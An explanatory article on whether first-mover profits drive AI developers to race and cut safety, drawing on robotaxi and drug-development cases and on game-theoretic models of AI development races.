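# First-mover profits and racing among AI developers in autonomous driving and biotechnology

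## What the developers are racing for

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often compete to be the first to sell a new kind of product, such as a driverless taxi or a drug that software helped to design. Observers commonly call this competition a race, and many fear that a company will skip precautions to win if it expects the winner to take most of the profit. Autonomous driving and biotechnology (here, mainly the development of new drugs) are good places to examine that fear because companies in both industries have had to satisfy engineers, regulators and paying customers, and have left a record of what happened.

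### The argument

The fear rests on a chain of four claims, most of which appear in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*:

1. The first firm to sell a product of a given kind takes most of the profit from it.
2. Firms believe this, and so they hurry.
3. Hurry reduces the effort that firms put into safety.
4. The prize that makes firms hurry also makes it hard for them to cooperate on safety.

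The first mover is the first firm to sell a working product of a given kind. In a winner-take-most market, one firm earns far more than an equal share of the total profit. The opening claim is that AI products create winner-take-most markets and that the first mover wins them.

Any of the four claims can be false while the others are true. For example, the profit from being first may be small, because a fast follower (a firm that enters soon after the first mover and learns from its entry) may avoid the first mover's mistakes and earn more. Firms could still race, because they act on the profit they expect. If they all overestimate it, they will race as hard as they would if their estimates were correct.

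Even developers who believe in the prize may not be able to move much faster, because some work has a minimum duration. For example, a cancer trial that measures survival after two years takes at least two years.

Firms can also move quickly without sacrificing safety. A firm can speed up development by adding engineers or test cars while keeping its testing standards the same. If it would lose its permit after an accident, careful testing may even be the quickest way to a product it can keep selling. The danger is a race to the bottom, in which each firm reduces its safety effort because its rivals might, and all end up worse off than if none had.

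Rivals who want the same prize may still accept a common safety rule if it binds all of them and each can check that the others obey. They may also refuse to cooperate for reasons unrelated to the prize, such as distrust or fear of breaking competition law.

If developers greatly overestimate the profits from being first, better information might make them race less. If the profits are real but the law keeps safety above an acceptable minimum, the race could be harmless or even welcome, since passengers and patients would get the products sooner.

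### What "first" can mean

A firm can be the first to invent something, to patent it, to win a regulator's approval for it, to sell it, or to sell it at scale. Different firms often achieve these firsts. A university laboratory may discover how to treat a disease, a small company may patent a molecule that does so, and a larger company with a different molecule may reach pharmacies earlier. From here on, "first mover" means the firm that makes the first sale.

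Even who makes the first sale depends on how narrowly one defines the product. Three companies were offering rides around San Francisco in 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sold driverless rides across the city. Zoox, owned by Amazon, gave free rides from a storefront to a dozen or so chosen destinations, with a wider free service for invited users. Tesla covered a much larger territory, from San Jose to Berkeley, but kept a safety driver behind the wheel of every car. Each company could truthfully announce a "first" of some kind, but only Waymo was running robotaxis there in the strict sense of cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver.

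First-mover advantage is the extra share or profit that a firm earns because it entered first, other things being equal. In practice, first movers usually differ from their rivals in other ways too. Waymo, for example, entered early but also has the backing of one of the world's richest companies. If it eventually earns most of the profit in robotaxis, its early entry will be only one possible explanation.

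### Share, valuation and profit

People who say that a company is "winning" may have any of three measures in mind, and the measures can point in different directions.

A firm's market share is its fraction of all sales in a market, so it depends on how the market is defined. Waymo is the biggest robotaxi company, as Dnistran noted in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. In the wider market for rides, where human drivers still do most of the driving, robotaxis have a modest share. The research firm YipitData estimated that they accounted for 15 percent of the value of orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*.

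In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, usually calculated from what they paid for part of it. It reflects the profits they hope the company will earn later, and they may be wrong.

Waymo's position looks very different when measured by profit. By October 2026 the company was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 American metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). Yet Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division lost about $5.50 for each dollar of revenue. As Hong pointed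 out, it also holds other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. An empty car earns no fare, but it still wears out and uses electricity. A company opening new cities also pays for cars and testing long before it collects fares there. A loss at this stage is therefore equally compatible with large profits later and with no profits ever, and nobody can tell which to expect by counting rides.

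### How the robotaxi business works

A robotaxi company needs a driving system, permission to use it, a fleet of cars and a way for passengers to order them.

Waymo's driving system combines software with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its cars drive in areas that the company has already mapped. The software identifies what is around the car, predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Developing the software is very expensive. Copying it into another car costs little, but expanding to another city is expensive because the company must map the streets and test there. Testing lasted 14 to 15 months in both Atlanta and Dallas, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026).

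Companies need permission to operate autonomous vehicles place by place in the United States, because Congress has failed to pass a national safety law and the rules vary by state and city (Infobae, *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis*, 2026). New York, Chicago and Washington had still not legalised driverless cars in October 2026. A company needs approval from both the city and the state even to test an autonomous system in New York (Khalifeh, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, 2026). Texas has required less of companies, but since May 28, 2026 it has also required state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles (Texas DMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

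California has one of the longer approval processes, and it involves two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy the car commercially. Mishra (2026) reported that new rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, companies in its pilot programs may not charge fares, while those in its deployment programs may if they also hold a DMV deployment permit. The CPUC authorized the pilots in May 2018 and approved the first driverless deployment permit about four years later, in June 2022.

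These steps delay the first mover but can also protect it, since later rivals must complete them too. The lead time is the interval between the first firm's entry and the second's. In this industry, a company may have a long lead in one city and none in another.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in service in autumn 2026, according to *Robotaxis : Waymo grossit à toute allure, mais l'Europe doit encore patienter* (Lautier, 2026). The carmaker Geely builds Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, in China, and Waymo adds the driving system in Arizona. The Ojai costs about $75,000 less to produce than the Jaguar it replaces, but an American tariff of 102.5 percent on Chinese electric vehicles cancels out much of that saving. The cars also need charging, cleaning, repairs and parking.

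Passengers order the car through an app, which may belong to the robotaxi company or to a ride-hailing company that already has millions of users. Waymo has its own app, and in March 2025 it also began working with Uber in Austin. The firm with the best driving system may not keep most of the fare, because the carmaker, the fleet operator and the owner of the app all want part of it.

### How the drug business works

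Drug development begins with discovery, in which researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that changes what the protein does. They test promising molecules on cells and animals. If the results are good enough, the company asks a regulator for permission to test the drug in people.

Those tests, called clinical trials, normally come in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and tolerable doses in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug appears to work, and at what dose, typically in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never win approval, and development from discovery to sale commonly takes ten years or more.

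A company with good results then applies for approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use, and other countries' regulators make their own decisions. FDA approval lets the company sell the drug across the whole country at once, whereas a robotaxi company has to win its market city by city.

The main barrier to copying the drug is its patent, which lets the owner prevent others from making or selling it, normally for 20 years from the date of filing. Companies usually file before they begin trials in people, so much of the term has run out by the first sale, though the law in many countries restores some of it. Once the protection ends, other manufacturers can sell generic copies, usually at far lower prices.

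Being first in drug development often means having the first approved drug that works by a given biological mechanism, known as a first-in-class drug. A patent on that drug's molecule does not usually prevent a rival from developing another molecule for the same target, so a first-in-class drug can face competition while its patent is still in force.

Companies use AI mostly in drug discovery. It can suggest targets, predict protein shapes, propose molecules and estimate which will be toxic. Some companies also use it to design trials and find suitable patients. AI may bring a drug to its first trial sooner, but it cannot make a disease progress or a patient recover faster, so a company that saves a year in the laboratory still has to wait for the trial results.

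### Why investors pay before there is any profit

Both businesses spend most heavily before they know whether they have a product. A drug company pays for years of trials before its first sale, and a robotaxi company pays for software, mapping and test drives before its first fare. A successful product can be very profitable, because many approved drugs cost little to make compared with their price, and a working driving system can run thousands of cars without drivers' wages. Investors will therefore accept a high chance of losing their money for a stake in the rare success.

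Investors seldom provide all the money at once. Backers of a small drug company often pay for one phase of trials and wait for the result before financing the next, and a larger company may buy the drug or the whole business along the way. Waymo has raised money from Alphabet and outside investors, and Hong reported that it closed a $5 billion loan, its first debt financing, in October 2026.

Sums of this size are good evidence that investors expect a prize, but they don't reliably show who will win it, since investors may be funding several rival companies when only one will win.

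### The term "arms race"

Writers often call competition between AI developers an arms race. The term comes from military history, where it describes states that build up weapons in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Each state becomes less secure as the other grows stronger, and no higher authority can reliably enforce a truce.

A commercial race differs in several ways. Two firms can both profit in the same market, so coming second can still pay well. There may also be no finishing line, since AI companies might keep competing to stay ahead without ever reaching a final product, as Askell and colleagues observed. The result also depends on people outside the race, because passengers can keep using human drivers and doctors can keep prescribing an older drug.

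Regulators can take away a market that a leader has already won. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. It called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets too, though the order covered only California. Lawmakers can also limit in advance how much a leader could gain. Infobae reported that a bill in Washington, D.C. would limit each operator to 200 vehicles and delay commercial service until 2028. Under that cap, even the first company to arrive could not fill the city with its cars.

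Courts decide whether a patent is valid, what a company owes to the people it injures, and whether a challenged regulation stands. The Teamsters union has sued the California DMV over regulations that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). A ruling against such regulations could close a market to both the leader and its rivals.

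## The view that a large prize for being first makes developers cut safety

People who hold this view claim that even a firm with ordinary motives and a sincere wish to avoid accidents will release a product too early if waiting would give most of the profit to a rival.

People who hold this view argue that speed and safety compete for the same limited resources. An engineer who spends a month preparing a driving system for a new city cannot spend that month working out why it misreads roadworks. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, described the same trade-off in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The world would probably also have less time to work out how to make very capable systems do what people intend if every party placed enormous value on arriving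 first, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

The prize for being first gives both a firm and its rival a reason to race. Scarcity alone would not start a race, because a firm could accept being a little slower.

### Two firms and an early launch

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two firms are about to sell competing robotaxi services in one city, where the total profit will be 100. They split this profit equally, at 50 each, if both finish testing before they launch or if both launch early. If only one launches early, it takes a share *s* of the profit and its rival gets the rest. An early launch carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs the firm 60, so skipping the remaining tests costs it 6 on average.

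Suppose that *s* is 70 percent. One firm's expected earnings are then:

| The firm's choice | If the rival finishes testing | If the rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Finish testing | 50 | 30 |
| Launch early | 70 − 6 = 64 | 50 − 6 = 44 |

Each firm earns more by launching early, whatever its rival does, so both launch early and earn 44 each. They would earn 50 each if both finished their tests first. Neither can achieve this alone, because a firm that finishes its tests while its rival launches early earns only 30.

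Launching early is more profitable than waiting only if *s* is above 56, whatever the rival does. Against a rival that waits, launching early earns *s* − 6 and waiting earns 50. Against a rival that launches early, launching early earns 44 and waiting earns 100 − *s*. At 55 percent, both firms wait, because launching early would earn 49 instead of 50 against a rival that waits, and 44 instead of 45 against one that launches early. A fall in the first mover's share from 57 to 55 percent is therefore enough to make both firms run the tests they would otherwise skip.

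The threshold is half the profit plus the average cost of an accident to the firm. If the chance of an accident doubled to 20 percent, the threshold would rise to 62 percent. External harm, which is damage the firm does not pay for, does not raise the threshold. If each accident also did 400 worth of damage to pedestrians and other drivers, two early launches would cause 80 of external harm on average, nearly as much as the industry's whole profit, but the threshold would stay at 56 percent unless the law made the firms pay.

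Firms can also race for a prize that does not exist. Suppose both believe that *s* is 70 percent, but launching early would actually win no extra share. Both launch early and earn 44, as they expected. Since neither launches alone, neither finds out what launching alone would have earned.

### Learning from tests and from a rival's launch

Unlike the two firms in the robotaxi example, which know the odds of an accident, the developer of a new technology often doesn't know whether its product is safe and has to find out by testing or selling it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model based on this uncertainty.

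Two firms each have a product that is either safe or unsafe, and each decides whether to launch it in the first of two periods. A safe product earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe at launch, and the firm pays for part of the harm. An early launch therefore shows for certain whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that waits spends the first period on tests, which never fail a safe product but may pass an unsafe one.

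Choi and colleagues represent the first-mover advantage as *k*, the fraction of the market a firm keeps if it launches alone, its product proves safe and the other firm joins later. This fraction is between half and all of the market. They also let the two products share risks. AI developers often adapt the same few underlying AI models and may inherit the same faults, so if one product is unsafe, the other is more likely to be too.

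For most of their analysis they assume that an early launch, taken by itself, loses money on average. If tests are perfect, the firms would jointly do best to wait, since a launch would teach them nothing that testing would not. Their only reason to launch early is pre-emption, which means acting earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. Its value to a firm is

*δ* × (probability that both products are safe) × (*k* − ½),

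where *δ* is the weight of the second period relative to the first. The probability that both products are safe matters because a firm whose rival has an unsafe product will have the later market to itself anyway.

Another invented example shows why similar technology makes a race more likely. A safe product earns 100 a period for a firm alone in the market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 100. Each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and both periods count equally. A firm that launches early and alone therefore loses 10 on average in the first period (45 minus 55). If the first mover keeps 80 percent of the later market, it gains 30 over an equal split whenever both products are safe. Products with identical risks are both safe 45 percent of the time, so pre-emption is worth 13.5 on average. That exceeds the loss of 10, so each firm launches early whatever it expects the other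 to do. Each can then expect 17.5 over the two periods, compared with 22.5 if both had waited.

If the products' risks are unrelated, both are safe only about 20 percent of the time, and pre-emption is worth about 6, which is too little to make a firm launch alone. But two firms that launch together split the market and the first-period loss, so each loses 5 on average, and a gain of 6 is enough to justify following a rival. Either both firms wait or both launch, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute a joint launch to the fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off waiting, but a credible rumour about a rival's plans could be enough to make them launch. With a first-mover share of 60 percent instead of 80, pre-emption would be worth at most 4.5, and both would wait.

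In the same model, firms can also be too slow to launch. Suppose the two products have identical risks, with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and that tests catch only three in four unsafe products. The first mover would keep 60 percent of the later market. If one firm launches early, the other learns from that launch whether its own product is safe. The pioneer can expect to earn 4 and the follower 16, for a total of 20. If both wait and rely on their imperfect tests, each can expect about 7, for a total of about 14. The firms would earn more together if one of them went first, but neither does because each expects to earn more if both wait. The first-mover advantage is too small to make up for the risk of launching before knowing whether the product is safe.

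Whether firms err by racing or by holding back depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. Choi and colleagues analyzed the case in which an unsafe product costs a firm as much as a safe one earns. When a product is only slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe, firms tend to race. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, they tend to hold back, and above about 73 percent no firm launches early, with or without competition. A bigger first-mover advantage can make hesitant firms race, but only when that chance is below two-thirds.

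Better tests don't reliably stop the race. Where the first-mover advantage is large and the danger comparatively low, better testing widens the range of cases that count as a race to the bottom, because it makes waiting the better choice for the two firms together but each still launches.

Choi and colleagues remark that their framework also suits autonomous vehicles, whose makers use similar technologies and can learn the risks only from tests and real roads, but they do not analyze the case. Waymo's freeway service looks something like an early launch in the model, since the company sold rides, encountered a danger at construction zones and withdrew the service, and its rivals could learn from the episode without suffering the consequences themselves. The fit is loose because a product in the model is either safe or unsafe, while a driving system can handle city streets well and construction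 zones badly.

### How much a small lead matters

The firms in Choi and colleagues' model start level, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams of unequal ability, each trying to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses how much safety to build in (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the technology. If the winner's safety level is 0.2, the technology has a 20 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

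Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.7. If the rival takes no precautions, the leader can still win with a safety level of just under 0.2, which leaves about an 80 percent chance of disaster. Against a rival with a capability of 0.3, the leader could win with a safety level of almost 0.6, so in this model a closer race makes disaster more likely.

How much teams cut safety depends on how much they mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) allows that they may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because the first-mover advantage is not especially strong. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call the opposite attitude "enmity", and the danger of a disaster grows with it.

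They also found that when teams are hostile enough, the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn about each other's capabilities. In a preliminary draft, Emery and colleagues traced this result to the assumption that any lead guarantees victory. They instead assumed that a lead only improves a team's chances, and defined "decisiveness" as how strongly a small lead raises the probability of winning.

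In most cases examined, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because a small sacrifice of safety raises a team's chance of winning the prize by more. When teams learn how capable their rivals are, they can relax if they are far apart but cut corners if they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races, so public knowledge of capabilities tends to make other races safer.

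The effect may differ between industries because a small lead is more decisive in some than in others. A drug company that is a month ahead in the laboratory may still lose because its molecule fails in a trial. A month's lead may matter much more between two companies with working robotaxis that are waiting for the same city to open.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the losers, because losers are usually the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because every team is tempted to leave precautions to the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among human players. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done.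 The experiment supports the claim that people cut safety to catch up when doing so can win a prize, but it cannot show how large the prize is in a real market.

### Whether more rivals make the race worse

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that races with more firms are less dangerous under fairly mild conditions.

Polborn begins with the Manhattan Project. In 1942 some of its scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoir that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind. The project went ahead after calculations put the chance of ignition at slightly under three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so exactly, and he sees the episode as an example of people who dreaded a catastrophe but risked it to win.

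In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make that version stronger, and so more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe that hits every player. The danger depends only on the least restricted version. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own choice, all players are equally strict. The player that values winning most determines how strict they can be.

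Polborn gives a formula for the chance of catastrophe in a simple version of his model where danger rises in proportion to looseness. Suppose the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If strength moderately improves the odds of winning (an exponent of 3 in his formula), the risk is about 7 percent with two players and 3 percent with ten. If strength is nearly decisive (an exponent of 30), the risk is about 42 percent with two players and 21 percent with ten. These are the least risky equilibria. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because once one player has abandoned all restraint, the others gain nothing by keeping theirs.

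The risk is greatest with two developers, because each has a good chance of changing who wins by loosening its restrictions a little. With ten developers, a slightly stronger product seldom changes who wins, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for its maker. This finding holds if the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. A single developer has no one to beat and takes no risk.

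A year later Polborn co-wrote a paper that reached the opposite conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which makes both an early arrival of AGI and a catastrophe more likely. The two papers describe different decisions. In the earlier model, the only drawback of restrictions is a weaker product, and the least restricted product determines the danger for everyone, whereas in the later one safety competes with speed for a limited budget. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger would first have to know which model fits the industry.

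Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that the effect of adding competitors can depend heavily on where the danger comes from. In his model, each AI laboratory chooses how much computing power to put into making its systems more capable. If the total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, adding laboratories makes each one race harder. If each laboratory brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated.

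Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also explain why, once there are enough firms, each keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris. A catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it had stayed out, so it may as well race and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to slow down itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar possibility, which they call pacing, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

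*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the most extreme version of this argument. If the winner takes everything and a catastrophe destroys winner and loser alike, the catastrophe cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, so only the fear of losing affects the choice. This conclusion is too strong when a player's own restraint lowers the risk. In Polborn's model, the leading players hold back when one more step would add enough danger.

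Robotaxis and drugs are even further from that limit. A robotaxi company can lose its permit after a crash, and a drugmaker can lose years of work if its drug proves harmful, while their rivals carry on. The robotaxi example fits these industries better than the models of shared catastrophe do, because it assigns the loss from an accident to the firm that took the risk.

### What the models assume about the prize

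Other researchers have modeled the race as a repeated game in which teams choose each round whether to take precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development is slower and more expensive, and only teams that skip precautions risk a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the benefit in proportion to speed, so a slower team still earns something, and a team caught ignoring safety may earn nothing.

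*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how AI models play such a game, uses harsher rules. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. After a hidden number of rounds, the leader receives a prize of 100 but may then lose all its earnings, with a risk that depends on its unsafe moves. A company that finishes behind faces no such risk but gets no part of the prize.

| Model | What it assumes about the prize |
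|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | The best performer wins, however small its lead |
| Emery and colleagues | One team wins, and a lead improves its odds |
| Choi and colleagues | A lone first mover with a safe product keeps more than half of the later market |
| Polborn | A stronger product brings better odds of winning, or a larger share |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first |
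| Gan | Earlier arrival improves a laboratory's position in a contest for a commercial prize |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The winner takes everything |
| *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* | Teams share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | The leader gets 100, and tied leaders split it |

Every entry in the right-hand column is an assumption. The main weakness of the formal case is that none of these researchers measured how much more a firm earns by being first.

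Choi and colleagues do give reasons to expect an advantage in AI. Early users supply data that improves the product, a good model can help build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. The rising cost of training leading models may also leave room for fewer firms. But they acknowledge that these effects may vary in strength, and cite research suggesting that data helps a leader less when rivals can get similar data or when a system soon stops learning from more of it. These reasons make a *k* above one half plausible, but they don't establish whether it is 55 percent or 80 percent, and in the examples above that difference determines whether firms race.

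Gan comes closest to estimating the size of the prize's effect. He calculates that three racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk in his calculation if racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. Each share is the average of two results, one from removing the contest first and the other from first removing the laboratories' neglect of the danger to others.

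The figures depend on inputs that Gan calls illustrative. He assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes them choose that share. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from the behaviour he wants it to explain. The method finds no answer if the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because no strength of contest then makes laboratories choose that share.

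A defender can reply that developers will cut safety if they believe the prize is large, even if it isn't. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model starts from what firms believe about being first, and the robotaxi firms above raced for a share that did not exist. This is a fair answer to the objection that the prize may be imaginary, but it requires evidence of what developers expect to earn by being first, and these papers do not provide that either.

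Even a good estimate of the first mover's share of sales would not show how much profit it will earn. Choi and colleagues assume that each firm's payoff is proportional to its market share, so a firm that keeps 80 percent of a safe market keeps 80 percent of the profit. But Waymo, for example, could keep its lead in robotaxi rides and never earn a profit.

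## The view that being first is overrated, and the conditions that decide it

Business schools and consultants of the 1970s and early 1980s taught firms to enter new markets before their rivals, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Two Stanford professors, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), questioned that advice in *First-Mover Advantages*, which reviewed the research and set out how being first could help or hurt a firm. They also complained that researchers often counted followers as first movers and took a large market share as proof of success without looking at profits.

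The advice to be first persisted after the review. Lieberman and Montgomery recalled in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) that companies and their investors rushed to be first into internet markets in the 1990s without asking what would protect an early lead. Most of those companies failed. The management writer Gary Hamel blamed unsound business plans and bad timing, so the failures are weak evidence against being first. They are better evidence that firms will race before anyone has checked how much winning is worth.

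### What a first mover can gain and lose

A firm that starts early may gain a technological lead, because it can obtain the patents and has longer to learn how to make the product cheaply. It may also take scarce resources, such as the best sites or the most familiar name, before rivals want them. Its customers may stay because changing supplier could mean retraining staff, replacing software or giving up frequent-flyer points. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each customer as more people use it.

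Followers have advantages that offset those of the first mover. They can learn its technology by hiring its engineers, reading its research and taking its product apart. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Mansfield's 1981 finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what it had cost the first firm, and that rivals had copied 60 percent of the patented innovations within four years. If the first mover spent $100 million on development, an imitator would spend about $65 million and could recover its investment at a price too low for the first mover to recover its own. The first mover may also have to teach customers what the product is for, and followers can then sell to the same customers without that expense.

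Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) reappraised their earlier paper in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* and pointed out that resources taken early may turn out to be the wrong ones. At the start, nobody knows which design will work best or which customers will want it. A follower can wait until this is clearer and buy only what it needs.

A successful first mover may also be slow to change. Its factories are built for the first version of the product, and a better version would take sales from the old one, a problem newcomers don't have. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines, but it lost its place in the market when banks began to need computer systems that could transfer money electronically.

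### Who collects the profit when rivals can copy

A firm can be first with a good product while another firm collects the profit. Teece (1986) argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to profit from the invention, such as factories, sales forces, permits or customers.

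How easily rivals can imitate an innovation depends mainly on the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a chapter that sets out the same framework, calls these factors the regime of appropriability and warns that patents do not work in practice as they do in theory.

Who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it. Suppose a new medical device would earn 100 a year, but only if a company whose sales force already visits every hospital agrees to sell it. If three inventors can supply equally good devices, the sales company can make them bid against each other and keep nearly all of the 100. If instead one inventor has a patent that nobody can get around, and a dozen companies have suitable sales forces, the companies must bid for the device and the inventor keeps nearly all of the 100. Being first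 matters only if it helped the inventor get the patent or build its own sales force.

Matsushita, a Japanese electronics maker, built a strategy on complementary assets. According to *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993), it generally let Sony innovate and then relied on its own skill in manufacturing and marketing. Its nickname, *maneshita denki*, means "electronics that have been copied".

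In 2005, Constantinos Markides and Paul Geroski recommended that large, established firms should usually be fast followers. Lieberman and Montgomery explain the reasoning. A new kind of product often begins with several competing designs, until most makers converge on a dominant design that meets most customers' needs at a relatively low cost. An established firm that enters as this happens, just before sales start to grow quickly, avoids paying for the designs that fail and can use its existing factories and sales force to supply a mass market. It may also lose little by waiting, since established firms are often poor at radical innovation.

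A follower that waits too long may find the first mover entrenched or the market full of other followers. To avoid this, it has to do its own research and build its skills well before it enters. Fast following may postpone a race without preventing it, because several large companies could be waiting for the same moment to enter. They would at least know more about the product's dangers by then.

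Markides and Geroski's advice applies to products that are entirely new. A company that already sells an earlier generation of a product, or sells the same product in another place, faces less uncertainty and may do better by going first. Samsung, for example, entered each new generation of memory chips before its rivals, charged high prices while it had little competition, and used the profits to prepare for the next generation. A start-up has a different reason to go first. It lacks the factories and sales force that make following profitable, and its founders may hope to sell the business to a follower.

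### How fast the market and the technology change

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that the value of being first depends on how fast the market and the technology change. Lieberman and Montgomery reproduce Suarez and Lanzolla's scheme, with an example for each combination.

| | The market changes slowly | The market changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The technology changes slowly | Scotch tape: a lasting advantage is likely if something protects the first mover | Sewing machines: a lasting advantage is likely if the first mover can serve new groups of customers as they appear |
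| The technology changes quickly | Digital cameras: an advantage is unlikely, even for a short time | Personal computers: a short-lived advantage is possible, but a lasting one is unlikely |

When technology changes quickly, the main danger to the first mover is a better product, and protection against copying helps little. Patents and experience with the old technology lose their value. A fast-growing market is less of a threat, but the first mover needs enough production capacity and a wide enough sales network to reach the new customers before rivals do.

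The scheme has no fixed measure of "slow" and "fast", so someone who already knows which firm won can easily classify the market to fit the result. A study of European mobile telephone companies provided a firmer test of the scheme. Jaime Gómez, Lanzolla and Juan Pablo Maicas reported in 2016 that the first movers in second-generation networks lost their advantages in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This is what Suarez and Lanzolla would predict, though the study covers only one change of technology in one industry.

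### What happened to first movers' market share

Early studies usually found that first movers had a large advantage in market share. Many used a database called PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), in which companies reported on their own business units. In one study of consumer goods, businesses that described themselves as pioneers had an average share of 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for early followers and 12 percent for late entrants. Another study, using different data, estimated that the second brand in a market would get 71 percent of the first brand's share, which would give the first about 58 percent of a market with only two brands. In the examples based on Choi and colleagues' model, firms raced when the first mover could keep 80 percent of the market and waited when it could keep 60 percent.

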